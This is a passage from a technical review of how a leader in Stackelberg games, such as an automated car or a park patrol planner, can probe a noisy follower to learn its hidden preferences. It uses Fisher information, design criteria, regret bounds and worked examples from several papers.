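A rough calculation doesn't support this. Suppose the leader expects its next observation to settle what the driver is doing. As the leader becomes more confident that α is above 1/2, the score for nudging rises, and merging ahead overtakes it at about 80 per cent confidence. If the leader becomes less confident, the nudging ends quickly, because merging behind is already better at 43 per cent. A brief misreading of the other car's motion may therefore have stopped the exploration. With expected reward gain, a small misreading could not have done so, because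 nudging started at 5.61, merging ahead at 5.44 and merging behind at 1. If a misreading did stop the exploration, the run shows the benefit of a bigger bonus more than the benefit of information sufficiency.

The run at α = 0.2 supports the method less clearly. Geary and colleagues note with approval that only this car ruled out every chance of the best outcome before settling for less. Once the nudge has shown that α is below 1/2, a merge ahead succeeds with probability 4/9 and has an expected payoff of −4.22. The bonus of 6.42 raises its score to 2.20, above the 1 from merging behind, so the car tries it. By the payoff table, that attempt makes sense only if the leader will meet the same driver for at least seven rounds, but a merge normally happens once. In the simulation the car backed off in time, so the loss was smaller than the table implies, but a real driver might not leave enough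 room to back off.

These runs are only illustrative because the payoffs were set by hand and the simulated driver responded exactly as the leader's model assumed. They show that the choice of bonus can change what a car does, but not how often using expected reward gain would improve a merge or cause a collision.

### When both drivers think they lead

In the examples so far, the other driver has accepted the role of follower. Geary and colleagues (2020) define conflict as a situation in which players disagree about who leads and, as a result, arrive at different pure-strategy equilibria. This happened in their experiment with human participants, when people told to drive as if in a rush met an aggressive automated car and the two cars crashed.

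Altruism makes conflict less common because a sufficiently altruistic driver prefers the outcome the other driver wants. The cutoff works like the follower's switching points and is 1/2 for each driver if their stakes are equal. Conflict then arises when both drivers are below 1/2 and insist, or both are above it and defer. If each driver's altruism is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, half of all pairs conflict. The 2020 paper calls this share the area of conflict, which is 1 when altruism plays no part and 0.39 under the longer formula that includes both drivers' altruism.

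A leader whose own altruism is 0 therefore risks conflict with any driver whose α is below 1/2. In the 2022 paper, Geary and colleagues correct for this by changing the leader's predicted payoffs. If q is the probability that α is below 1/2, the corrected payoff of a move is

The expected payoff is (1 − q) × payoff if the other driver responds as a follower + q × payoff if the other driver acts as a leader, where q is the probability that the other driver acts as a leader.

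They combine the correction with a simpler payoff rule that two drivers could apply without communicating. A driver gets −1 for an accident it is responsible for, 1 for reaching its goal, and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, a follower always gives way to a leader merging ahead, since it gets at least 0 for giving way and −1 for a collision. A leader without the correction therefore always merges ahead, and two such cars would collide or reach a stalemate. With the correction, merging ahead is worth (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q. Under a uniform belief, this equals 0, the same as merging behind, so the leader has a reason to find out more about α first.

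In the simulations with the correction, the leader nudged first in both cases. It then gave way to the driver who posed a risk of conflict and merged ahead of the one who didn't.

The correction treats every driver with α below 1/2 as someone who believes they are leading. A selfish driver who accepts the follower's role would give way to avoid a crash, so the leader would hold back needlessly. This error is cautious, but the leader never learns which role the other driver has assumed. A fuller model would treat that role as a second hidden parameter, though the leader would then have to track a belief over both parameters.

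### Later attempts at the same problem

Little work has followed up on expected reward gain. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, a 2022 review, cites the paper, but nobody appears to have published an independent test of the method. Many planners still reward any change in the belief.

In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023), the car favours the actions it expects to change its current belief the most. The bonus is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between that belief and the one the car expects to hold later. In one simulation, an automated car estimated how fast the driver behind would like to travel, so that it could get fast drivers to move to the inner lane. The driver's preferred speed was 25 metres per second. After 50 seconds, the probing car's most likely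 value was 23.56, while that of a car that only watched was 19.86.

The probing car's decision depended only on whether the preferred speed was above its cutoff of 23 metres per second. Probing helped because it put the estimate on the correct side of that cutoff. But the bonus rewards the car just as readily for telling two slow speeds apart, which would not affect what it does. The car stops probing when its belief has almost stopped changing, even if its decision was settled long before.

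A robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) has a similar rule for asking questions. It interrupts a person whenever the entropy of its belief about the person's goal exceeds a penalty for interrupting. The aim is to ask only when the benefit outweighs the penalty, but entropy measures the robot's uncertainty, not the benefit of asking. If the robot doesn't know which of two dishes the person wants, but both start with chopping an onion, it could chop the onion and ask later.

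Shared steps of this kind are central to *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), which compares planners for a robot that helps a person cook one of up to 30 meals without being told which. The paper reports that maximising information gain led the robot to take many incorrect actions, because it steered the person towards revealing their goal without fully considering whether its own actions suited that goal.

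Their planner looks for critical decision points, where people with different goals would do different things next. It scores a situation by comparing the predicted next actions for every pair of goals and adding up the differences. It then looks several moves ahead and weighs this score against progress on the meal. In the cooking task, it identified the person's goal earlier and more accurately than both the information-gain method and a method that updated its belief from the person's actions without steering towards such points.

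The score still measures only how differently people would behave, even if the robot should treat them the same way. In the two-action game, followers with α = 0.5 and α = 0.9 respond differently to A2, so A2 would count as revealing even after the leader had settled on A1. This matters less in a kitchen, where different meals usually call for different help.

An information bonus may still be worth keeping despite these flaws. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) compares planners that account for future observations with planners that ignore them. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the true situation is partly hidden.) A planner that ignores future observations undervalues information because it gives no weight to being able to change course later. The paper shows that a bonus for expected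 information gain can make up for this undervaluing, as one did in the three-action game with a suitable λ.

A planner can also use the value of information to decide where to use its computing time. Observations matter for some beliefs and hardly at all for others, so the planner in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) compares acting without regard to the next observation with making a separate plan for each possible one. Where the difference is small, it drops the separate plans, with a bound on how much payoff this can lose. In the two-action game, a leader who knew that α was above 5/12 could plan to repeat A1 without working out what to do after any other response. It would plan in detail only for beliefs that leave open whether α is above or below 5/12.

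## Which move reveals most about a noisy follower?

One response from a noisy follower makes some values of α more likely and others less, but it can't rule any out. The leader therefore wants a move for which the probabilities of the follower's responses differ greatly depending on α.

Take again the follower whose α is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, with precision η = 1.

| Leader's move | Response | Probability if α = 0.2 | Probability if α = 0.6 | Responses needed |
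|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | B1 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 2 |
| A2 | B2 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 27 |
| A3 | B2 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 40 |

The last column shows roughly how many responses the leader needs to go from even odds to 99 to 1 in favour of 0.6, if that is the true value. Each response multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probabilities under the two values, so it adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log-odds. Even odds are 0 on this scale, and odds of 99 to 1 are 4.6. On average, a response to A1 adds 3.18, one to A2 adds 0.17, and one to A3 adds 0.11. Statisticians call this average increase the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two response distributions. It is zero when both followers respond identically and grows as their responses become easier to tell apart.

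A single response can mislead the leader. When the leader plays A2, a follower with α = 0.6 has a 31 per cent chance of playing B1, and each such response roughly halves the leader's odds on the true hypothesis.

### Fisher information

When α can take any value, the leader has to distinguish the true value from infinitely many others. The closest ones are the hardest to rule out. Fisher information measures how sharply the distribution of responses changes as the hidden parameter changes slightly. For a move A, it is

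I(θ | A) = average over B of [∂ ln P(B | A, θ) / ∂θ]².

For small δ, the divergence between the responses of two followers with parameters θ and θ + δ is about ½ × I × δ², where I is the Fisher information. Fisher information also limits how precisely θ can be estimated. From n independent responses to the same move, no unbiased estimate of θ can have a variance below 1/(nI). Under standard conditions, the variance of the maximum likelihood estimate is close to this limit when n is large.

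A one-dimensional version of the quadratic game used by Chen and colleagues shows where the information comes from. The leader chooses a number x, the follower responds with a number u, and the follower's cost is

½qu² + rxu,

where the leader knows r but not q, which is positive. The cost is lowest at u = −rx/q. A noisy follower chooses u with probability density proportional to exp(−η × cost), and completing the square shows that this is a normal distribution with mean −rx/q and variance 1/(ηq). The terms of its log-density that contain q are

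½ ln q − ½ηqu² − ηr²x²/(2q).

Fisher information also equals minus the average second derivative of the log-density. Differentiating twice with respect to q and changing the sign gives

I(q | x) = ηr²x²/q³ + 1/(2q²).

The first term comes from the follower's average response. A larger x moves the averages for different values of q further apart, and a higher η makes each response a better guide to the average. The second term comes from the scatter of the responses, which depends on q but not on the leader's move.

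With η = r = 1 and q = 2, the information per response is (x² + 1)/8, so one response to x = 3 gives as much information as ten responses to x = 0. To estimate q with a standard error of 0.1, the leader needs about 80 responses to x = 3 or 800 to x = 0. The advantage of x = 3 is even greater if the leader doesn't trust the formula for the scatter, because the average response to x = 0 is zero for every q, so it can't help estimate q.

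In this example, the most informative move is always the largest one allowed, whatever q is. In the three-action game, the best probe depends on the number the leader is trying to learn. With two possible responses, the information about α is η² × s² × p(1 − p), where p is the probability of either response and s is how fast the difference between the follower's two payoffs changes with α. For A1, s is 15. For A2 and A3, it is 3. With η = 1, this gives:

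| True α | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.4 | 44.2 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 23.6 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

A1 is by far the most informative move when α is near its switching point of 7/15, because small differences in altruism then change the follower's response a lot. When α is 0.9, the follower accepts A1 more than 99 per cent of the time. Another acceptance does little to distinguish an α of 0.9 from 0.85, so A2 is the better probe.

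### Several unknowns at once

If θ has several components, Fisher information is a matrix. Each diagonal entry measures the information about one component when the others are known. The off-diagonal entries show how much a change in one component looks like a change in another. Multiplying the matrix by the number of responses and inverting the result gives the approximate variances and covariances of the estimates.

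To rank its moves, the leader has to reduce each matrix to a single number. Chen and colleagues consider three ways to do this: the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), the determinant and the smallest eigenvalue. The three can disagree. Suppose there are two unknown parameters and three possible moves, and the off-diagonal entries are zero:

| Move | Information about first parameter | Information about second parameter | Trace | Determinant | Smallest eigenvalue |
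|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 20 | 2 | 22 | 40 | 2 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

Maximising the trace selects X. This criterion avoids moves that yield little information in total, but it doesn't account for how that information is spread across the parameters, and a leader who kept playing X would never learn the second one. Chen and colleagues call this A-optimality and equate it with minimising the total variance of the estimates. Textbook A-optimality instead minimises the trace of the inverse matrix, which is the sum of the variances. It would rule out X, where that sum is infinite, and narrowly favour Z over Y (0.50 against 0.55).

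Y ranks highest by the determinant. Maximising the determinant shrinks the volume of the region that probably contains the true parameters, so it guards against leaving any combination of them completely unknown, though a large gain on one parameter can still make up for a small one on another. Unlike rankings by the trace or the smallest eigenvalue, the determinant's ranking stays the same if the designer measures a parameter in different units.

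Z ranks highest by the smallest eigenvalue, which measures the information about the combination of parameters the leader would know least well. This criterion suits a leader who could lose a lot from one bad estimate.

### Learning without counting the cost

The simplest algorithm by Chen and colleagues is for a leader who only wants to learn. Starting from a guess about θ, the leader repeats three steps:

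1. It computes the information matrix of every move as if its current estimate were true, and plays the move with the highest score.
2. It observes the follower's response.
3. It re-estimates θ by maximum likelihood, using all the moves and responses so far.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the leader can choose any x between 0 and 3 and always plays 3. If the follower first responds with −1.2, the maximum likelihood estimate of q is 2.87. A second response of −1.9 lowers the estimate to 2.10, close to the true value of 2. The estimate is easy to compute because the follower's cost is linear in q. Chen and colleagues prove that the log-likelihood then has a single peak, so a search can't get stuck at a lower one.

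Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true θ if every move is informative. They also prove that if a single move is the most informative at the true θ, the leader's choices converge to that move. The estimation error, multiplied by the square root of the number of rounds, then approaches a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of that move's information matrix. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many rounds.

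Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm in the quadratic game with three unknown parameters, whose true values were 20, 10 and 30. The leader chose two numbers between 10 and 100 in each round. Over 50 runs of 20 rounds each, they compared moves chosen by each of the three criteria with moves drawn uniformly at random. They report that the estimates varied less from run to run with every criterion than with random moves, but they show this only in plots of the distributions.

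The result is surprising because the theory favors random moves in this game. The algorithm scores each move by itself, so in the long run it settles on a single move. The average response to that move can't identify all three parameters, so the leader has to infer the rest from how the responses scatter around the average. With the costs used in the simulation, no single move's information matrix has a smallest eigenvalue above about 0.0035, while the average matrix for random moves has a smallest eigenvalue above 15. By the large-sample formula, 20 responses to one move would leave a standard error of almost 4 in the least-known combination of parameters, while 20 random moves would leave less than 0.1.

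One possible explanation is that the early estimates changed enough for the algorithm to try several different moves, most of them larger than a typical random one. Information matrices from separate rounds add up, so two moves that each leave one parameter unknown can together identify both. A leader could therefore vary its moves deliberately by keeping a running total of the matrices and choosing the move that most improves it.

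### Telling a few types apart by their paths

A leader may instead have a short list of possible follower types and see the follower's whole path rather than a single response. It can then plan its own path to make the predicted paths of the different types as far apart as possible.

In the simplest version, the leader and the follower are vehicles with linear dynamics. The follower tries to stay close to a version of the leader's path that depends on the follower's type, and its choices have normally distributed noise. The leader's path affects each type's predicted path but not the spread around it. If two types have the same spread, all the evidence comes from the distance between their predicted paths. When the predictions are d standard deviations apart, the log-odds in favour of the true type rise by d²/2 on average, so doubling the distance quadruples the average gain.

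With three or more types, the leader maximises the smallest distance between any two of them, because maximising the sum of the distances could leave two types indistinguishable. Suppose one plan leads the three types to positions 0, 0 and 10, and another leads them to 0, 3 and 6. The distances add up to 20 under the first plan and 12 under the second, but only the second separates every pair. This is the same idea as with the smallest eigenvalue, applied to pairs of types instead of combinations of parameters.

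Maximising a distance is hard for standard solvers because the problem can have many local peaks. The leader can use the convex–concave procedure, which replaces the difficult part with a straight-line approximation, solves the easier problem, and repeats from the new solution. This finds a good path but not necessarily the best one.

Active information gathering has been tested on simulated rovers in two games. In the first, the leader controls several rovers, and the follower chases one of them without the leader knowing which. The optimised plan sends the leader's rovers in different directions, so the follower's movement shows which one it is chasing. In the second, a driving assistant recommends a path along an L-shaped road to a driver who may tend to go slower than recommended, follow the recommendation or go faster. The leader replans at every step and tells the follower its planned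 path.

Over 100 simulations of the pursuit game, the error in the leader's belief was consistently smaller by orders of magnitude when the leading rovers took optimised paths than when they took random ones. In the driving game, the optimised recommendations had a clear advantage only after the first six seconds. The edges of the road left less room to tell the follower types apart, and a single recommended path gives the leader fewer options than several rovers. Random paths are a weak baseline, and these simulations don't show whether a leader acting normally would have done better or worse than random. The planner also left out collision avoidance, so it isn't ready for use around real drivers.

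### Inferring what a pursuer wants

A list of possible follower types doesn't help if the true type isn't on it. In *Strategic Inference in Stackelberg Games*, Hu, Ralston and colleagues (2025) model the follower as a pursuer whose intent is a number M that can take any value. The follower tries to keep its position close to M times the leader's position while limiting its control effort. It shadows the leader when M = 1 and mirrors the leader on the other side of the starting line when M = −1.

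The leader has its own target path. It travels its whole path before the follower sees that path and responds. The leader then estimates M from the follower's movements by maximum likelihood. Random disturbances push both off course. The leader chooses its controls to minimise its tracking error and effort, minus λ times the Fisher information about M.

The information depends on the square of a weighted sum of the leader's future positions, averaged over time. As in the quadratic example, a leader who stays at zero learns nothing, because M times zero is zero for every M. A leader who moves twice as far gets four times as much information. Unlike in that example, the information doesn't depend on the unknown number, so the leader can plan the most revealing path before it has any estimate of M and use the same policy in later encounters.

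Hu and colleagues varied how much the leader cared about its target relative to learning M:

| Weight on target relative to information | Fisher information about M |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.146 |
| 1 | 0.112 |
| 10 | 0.015 |
| 25 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.001 |

These amounts of information are small. The variance of the leader's estimate is at least 1 divided by the information, so the standard error after one encounter is at least 2.6 in the first row and at least about 32 in the last. The true M was 1, so even an error of 2.6 is too large to tell a follower who shadows the leader from one who mirrors it. Hu and colleagues suggest combining the estimates from repeated encounters, giving more weight to encounters in which the leader's path was more informative. In simulations of up to 30 encounters, leaders who sought information reduced their errors far below those of a leader who only followed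 its target.

Another objective rewards the leader directly for lowering the variance. Maximising Fisher information is an easier problem to solve, but it only lowers a bound on the variance, so the two objectives can favour different paths. In the simulations, both reached similar levels of information with somewhat different controls, and the Fisher information objective used slightly less effort. A weight of 10⁻⁷ on the variance gave about as much information as a weight of 0.65 on the Fisher information, so a designer can't carry the weight λ over from one measure to the other.

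Because information grows with the square of the distance, a large enough λ could make it worthwhile for the leader to go ever further off course. Hu and colleagues prove that a solution exists if the encounter is shorter than a limit that depends on λ, and in their experiments a solution also existed for longer encounters. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting the leader's moves to a fixed range.

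The follower in this model randomises its controls to hide its intent, but this doesn't work. The random choices average out almost instantly in continuous time, so its path depends only on its average control. The disturbances, rather than the randomising, limit the leader's precision. A follower who could change its controls only once a second would gain more from randomising, because each random choice would last long enough to affect its path.

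### Why mistakes can help

A more precise follower is always easier to learn about in the quadratic game, but not when the follower chooses from a short list of actions, because an exact best response then shows only which action the follower prefers. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) shows that a follower who makes mistakes can be much easier to learn from, since the frequency of each mistake shows how much the follower thinks it would lose by making it.

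Under quantal response, the log of the ratio of two actions' frequencies is η times the difference in their payoffs. In the three-action game with η = 1, suppose the follower answers A2 with B2 55 per cent of the time. The payoff difference, 3α − 1, is then ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2, so α is about 0.4. An exact best-responder with the same α would always answer B2, so the leader would learn only that α is at least 1/3.

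The strength of a preference can matter even for actions that a rational follower would never take. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the following game, where each cell again gives the leader's payoff first:

| Leader's action | Follower plays J1 | Follower plays J2 |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | (100, 0.9) | (0.9, 1) |
| I2 | (−99, 0.9) | (1.1, 1) |

The follower always does slightly better with J2, so against a follower that never makes mistakes, the leader should play I2 and earn 1.1. If the follower's precision is 7.6, a value estimated in earlier experiments with people, it plays J1 by mistake about 32 per cent of the time. I2 then has an expected payoff of about −31 and I1 of about 32. The leader needs to know that the follower loses only 0.1 by playing J1, and it can learn this only if the follower sometimes plays J1.

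Wu and colleagues consider a leader with m actions and a follower with n, where the leader knows none of the follower's payoffs. If the leader could see the follower's exact response probabilities, m well-chosen strategies would be enough to recover everything that affects the follower's behaviour, because there are m(n − 1) payoff differences to learn and each strategy reveals n − 1 of them. For example, the leader can play each of its pure actions in turn.

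In practice, the leader sees one action at a time and has to estimate the probabilities from counts. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of responses it then needs grows in proportion to

m × ln(mn/δ) / (ρε²).

With this many responses, the average error in the recovered payoffs is at most ε/η, except with probability δ. Here ρ is the lowest probability of any action the follower might take. The leader has to see the follower's rarest mistakes often enough to count them, so it needs more responses as those mistakes become rarer. A sufficiently accurate estimate also gives the leader a nearly optimal commitment against a follower that always plays its best response, provided that each follower action is clearly the best response to some leader strategy.

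There is therefore an ideal amount of noise. A follower who chooses almost at random reveals little about its preferences, and one who almost never errs reveals little about their strength. The Fisher information from A3 in the three-action game shows both effects. With α = 0.4, it is as follows:

| Precision η | Probability of the mistake, B1 | Fisher information about α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
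| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.000006 | 0.006 |

To estimate α with a standard error of 0.1, the leader needs about 36 responses at η = 2 and about 18,000 at η = 10.

People's precision seems to fall in the useful range. In the experiments that Wu and colleagues cite, human precision was between 4 and 16 when payoffs ran from 0 to 1. The follower's rewards in the three-action game run from 0 to 7, so a precision of 7 on the 0-to-1 scale corresponds to η = 1 here, and 14 to η = 2. These experiments were not about driving, however, and a driver choosing in a fraction of a second may be less precise.

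Wu and colleagues tested their method on randomly generated games with ten actions for each player. Playing each of the ten pure actions many times gave much better estimates than spreading the same number of responses over 100, 1,000 or 10,000 different strategies. Some tests used millions of responses, far more than any leader could collect from a single driver. Collecting that many is more realistic for an online shop that can pool responses from many similar customers.

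A second version of the method is meant for followers who are too precise for this to work well. If nearly all the responses to an action are the same, the leader replaces it with an even mixture of that action and a randomly chosen strategy. The follower may be closer to indifferent against the mixture and so make more informative mistakes. This improved the estimates for fairly precise followers, but the advantage faded as they approached exact best responses. All the followers were simulated, because Wu and colleagues couldn't get access to the existing data on human players. Both versions also assume the follower's precision is known.

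If the leader is wrong about the precision, it can misread the follower, but some moves are safer than others. Suppose α is 0.6 and η is 1, but the leader thinks η is 2. From the responses to A3, it would infer that the payoff difference 3α is 0.9 instead of 1.8, put α at 0.3, and wrongly conclude that A1 isn't worth playing. From the responses to A1, it would infer that 15α − 7 is 1 instead of 2 and put α at 0.53, which is also too low but still above 7/15, so it would make the right choice. A follower who accepts A1 more often than not must have α above 7/15, whatever its precision.

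## How should exploration and payoff be balanced over many rounds?

The right amount of exploration depends on when the leader's payoffs start to count. A park authority might spend a trial season learning how poachers respond to patrols and care only about how good its final patrol plan is. A shop that changes its price every day loses money on each bad price, including those it set to learn how customers respond.

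In the three-action game, these two goals require different first moves. If payoffs earned while learning don't count, the leader should play A1, because a single response shows which action is best. If every round counts and there are at least six rounds, the leader should start with A2, which is less informative but also less risky. *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) describes algorithms judged only on their last choice as "free to explore as much as possible".

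### Two ways to keep score

A leader who learns first can score itself by the Stackelberg sub-optimality of its final commitment. A leader who cares about every round adds up its losses over all T rounds, and the total is its regret:

Regret(T) = Σ (payoff from the best commitment − payoff from the commitment in round t).

The best commitment is the one the leader would choose if it knew the follower. When a different follower may arrive each round, as in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026), the best commitment is the one that does best against the mix of follower types.

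In the three-action game, a leader who always plays A3 has an expected regret of 8/15 per round, or 10.67 over 20 rounds. A leader who starts with A2 has a total expected regret of 47/15, however long the game lasts. *Regret Minimization in Stackelberg Games with Side Information* (2024) uses the standard term "no-regret" for an algorithm whose total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round falls to zero.

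Low regret and a good final choice pull against each other. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) studies a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds, and proves that less regret during learning means a larger minimum loss from the final choice. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives the relation as

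final loss ≥ exp(−C × regret),

where C is a positive constant. If regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds n, the final loss can fall no faster than a power of n. Trying every machine equally often makes it fall exponentially. That advantage may need many rounds to appear, and the 2008 paper found that low-regret methods can make the better final choice when n is small or moderate. The conflict can also be milder in a Stackelberg game, where the response to one move may help predict the response to another.

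Some leaders cannot avoid large regret. *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals* (2025) studies a leader who pays agents to choose particular options without knowing their preferences. The leader's regret must grow in proportion to the number of rounds if an adversary decides which agent comes next, each agent takes its best option, and the leader can pay for only one option at a time.

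It helps the leader to know the form of the follower's payoff. *No-Regret Learning in Dynamic Stackelberg Games* (Lauffer, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2022) achieves no-regret learning when that payoff is linear in unknown weights, at a rate that depends on the number of features. But *Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) considers players who share a reward that only the follower knows, and shows that even when this reward is linear, the amount of data the leader needs ranges from constant to exponential, depending on the reward's structure.

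### How many probes are worth buying?

A simple model shows how the number of probes should grow with the length of the game. Suppose each probe costs g in lost payoff, and after K probes the leader's commitment still loses c/√K per round. Over N rounds, the total loss is about

gK + cN/√K.

This slightly overcounts, because the second loss applies only to the N − K rounds without probes. Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives

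K = (cN/2g)^(2/3).

With N = 10,000, c = 1 and g = 0.5, the leader should make about 464 probes. It loses 232 in payoff from probing and another 464 from the remaining errors, for a total loss of 696. With 100 probes the total loss would be 1,050, and with 2,000 it would be 1,224.

In a game of N rounds, the number of probes worth making and the regret both grow as N^(2/3), so a game eight times as long justifies only four times as many probes. *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* (2022) gives the same rate as optimal for a buyer who offers prices to sellers with unknown costs. The rate arises there because the buyer has to compare a whole range of prices, whereas here it arises because the model assumes that the leader learns only from separate probes that reduce its payoff.

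The best number of probes depends on how quickly errors shrink. If the payoff is nearly flat around the best commitment, the loss per round after K probes may fall as c/K instead of c/√K. The best number of probes is then √(cN/g), or 141 in the example, and the total loss is also about 141. If ordinary moves are as informative as probes, the leader can skip the probes. With a loss of c/√t in round t, its regret over 10,000 rounds would be about 200.

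A leader who doesn't know N can spread out its probes so that it has made about (ct/2g)^(2/3) of them after t rounds. In the example, that is 22 probes after 100 rounds, 100 after 1,000 and 464 after 10,000. The total loss rises to about 928 because the leader plays many of the early rounds with a poor estimate.

### An algorithm for learning first

Bergerault and colleagues give an algorithm for a leader that will be judged on its final commitment. The follower is noisy, and its payoff is a weighted sum of d known features. The leader can't initially tell which strategy is most informative, because that depends on the weights it is trying to learn. It therefore starts with a warm-up, pretending that all the weights are zero and that the follower chooses at random. It uses that assumption to calculate in advance how often to play each pure action, so that no action's effect on the follower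 remains much more uncertain than the others'.

After the warm-up, the leader estimates the weights by maximum likelihood. It then repeatedly plays the strategy μ that maximises

trace of G⁻¹ I(μ),

and updates the estimate after each response. Here I(μ) is the Fisher information matrix of strategy μ, and G is the sum of the matrices from all rounds so far. Multiplying by the inverse of G gives less credit for information the leader already has.

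The earlier moves X, Y and Z give (30, 0), (20, 2) and (4, 4) units of information about two parameters. If the leader has already collected 100 units about the first parameter and 4 about the second, X scores 30/100 = 0.30, Y scores 0.70 and Z scores 1.04, so the leader plays Z.

The algorithm relies on the result that a mistake in the weights lowers the leader's payoff only if it changes the predicted response to either the best strategy or the one the leader wrongly thinks is best. Since the leader doesn't know in advance which strategies these are, the algorithm reduces uncertainty about the responses to all strategies.

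The leader's payoffs therefore don't affect the choice of probes. This makes the estimate useful if the leader's aims change, but the leader may collect information that its present decision doesn't need. In the terms used earlier, the method lacks information sufficiency.

### How fast the final loss can fall

Let R be the leader's largest payoff in absolute value, S a known limit on the length of the weight vector, and η the follower's precision. Bergerault and colleagues prove that after the warm-up and K further rounds, the final sub-optimality is at most of order

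R × √(d × (dηS + d + ln(1/δ))) / √K,

except with probability δ. This leaves out constants and slowly growing logarithmic factors. Halving the bound takes about four times as many responses.

They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√K rate in every game. For d of at least 32 and K of at least 4d, every algorithm has an average sub-optimality of at least (R/44) × √(d/K) in some game. This lower bound and the earlier upper bound both shrink as 1/√K, but the lower bound grows with √d and the upper bound with d. Bergerault and colleagues also state an upper bound on the average loss that grows with √d, but it does not follow directly from the earlier one.

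In the game behind the lower bound, the leader has d actions and the follower has two. The leader earns R whenever the follower picks its second action, and one secret leader action makes the follower slightly more likely to do so. With d = 32 and K = 3,200 rounds, the follower picks its second action with probability 0.5125 against the secret action and 0.5 against any other. A leader who divides the rounds equally sees 100 responses to each action. Each observed frequency then has a standard error of about 0.05, four times the 0.0125 difference the leader is trying to detect.

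The weak part of the guarantee is the warm-up. Its length grows with ηS × e^(2ηS), so it is very long when the follower is precise or its payoffs are large. Raising ηS from 1 to 5 multiplies the exponential factor alone by about 3,000. The proof requires that, by the end of the warm-up, the leader can predict the follower's payoff differences to within 1/η, and a follower who rarely errs reveals little about how strong its preferences are. The algorithm can run with a shorter warm-up or none, but then the proof no longer applies.

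### A test on simulated patrols

Bergerault and colleagues tested the method on a model of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, built from records of elephant movements. The model represents the park as a five-by-five grid with 23 accessible locations. The leader chooses probabilities over 23 ten-step patrol schedules, and the poacher then chooses a location. The poacher's payoff depends on three features: how much of the time patrols cover the location, how valuable it is, and the product of the two. Under the true weights on these features, full coverage cuts a location's value to the poacher by two thirds.

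The experiments used 50 random seeds for each method. One baseline drew a new random patrol strategy every round, and another drew one at the start and kept it. Three more learned from play at an equilibrium that someone else had already computed. One of these used maximum likelihood, and the other two used least squares. One of the least-squares baselines also observed the patrols' actions, which gave it twice as much data.

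On the original task of minimising the poacher's payoff, the active method roughly matched or beat all five. The closest to it was maximum likelihood using responses to the equilibrium patrol. The active method's advantage was clearer when the researchers gave the patrols new aims, such as protecting different areas, without collecting more data. They chose ten such aims from 500 random candidates to be as different as possible, which may favour a method that explores widely.

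The structure of the game helps explain the narrow margin on the original task. With 23 possible locations for the poacher, each patrol strategy yields up to 22 equations in only three unknown weights, so one well-chosen strategy can identify all three. The warm-up also made little difference. In tuning runs with 1,600 observed poacher actions, the best version with a warm-up used only 50 rounds, and performance was similar across the settings tried.

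In a second test, only one leader action affected the follower's payoff and was therefore informative. The others guaranteed the leader a payoff of 3/4. When the leader played the informative action, the follower's response gave the leader 1 with probability 0.88 and 0 otherwise, so that action was also the best. Over 100 seeds, the active method found it quickly while the random methods had difficulty, and the gap widened as the researchers added uninformative actions. Playing the informative action alone gives about 4,000 times as much Fisher information as mixing evenly over 100 actions.

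*The Fallacy of Minimizing Cumulative Regret in the Sequential Task Setting* (2024) proves that when learners use data from one task to make decisions in another, keeping regret low in the first limits how well they can choose in the second. That favors a separate trial phase, but such a phase is harmless only if its outcomes don't matter. In a real park, poachers would be killing animals while the authority tried out informative patrols.

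### Paying for information while playing

Chen and colleagues designed their second algorithm for a leader who pays for every move. In round t, the leader chooses the move x that minimises

expected cost of x − λ_t × information from x,

using its current estimate of θ for both terms. Information here is one of the scores based on Fisher information, such as the smallest eigenvalue. Otherwise the algorithm is the same as their simpler one for a leader who only wants to learn.

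The weight λ_t has to shrink because Fisher information doesn't fade as the leader learns. In the earlier one-dimensional game with q = 2, one response to x provides (x² + 1)/8 units of information, even if the leader already knows q. Suppose the leader's expected cost is (x − 1)², so its best move is 1. With a fixed weight of 1, the leader plays 8/7 forever and loses about 0.02 a round, or 204 over 10,000 rounds. With a weight of 1/t, it would lose about 0.03 in total. Information gain, by contrast, falls towards zero as the belief sharpens.

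Chen and colleagues also tie the weight to how far the estimate last moved. In their simulation, λ_t is about 40 million divided by t if the estimate has just moved by more than 2, and close to zero if it has moved by less. The starting figure is huge because single moves carry so little information in this game. At the true parameter values, no move has a smallest eigenvalue above about 0.0035, so the bonus is at most about 140,000 in the first round and 1,400 in the hundredth. A designer would have to choose a new figure for another game.

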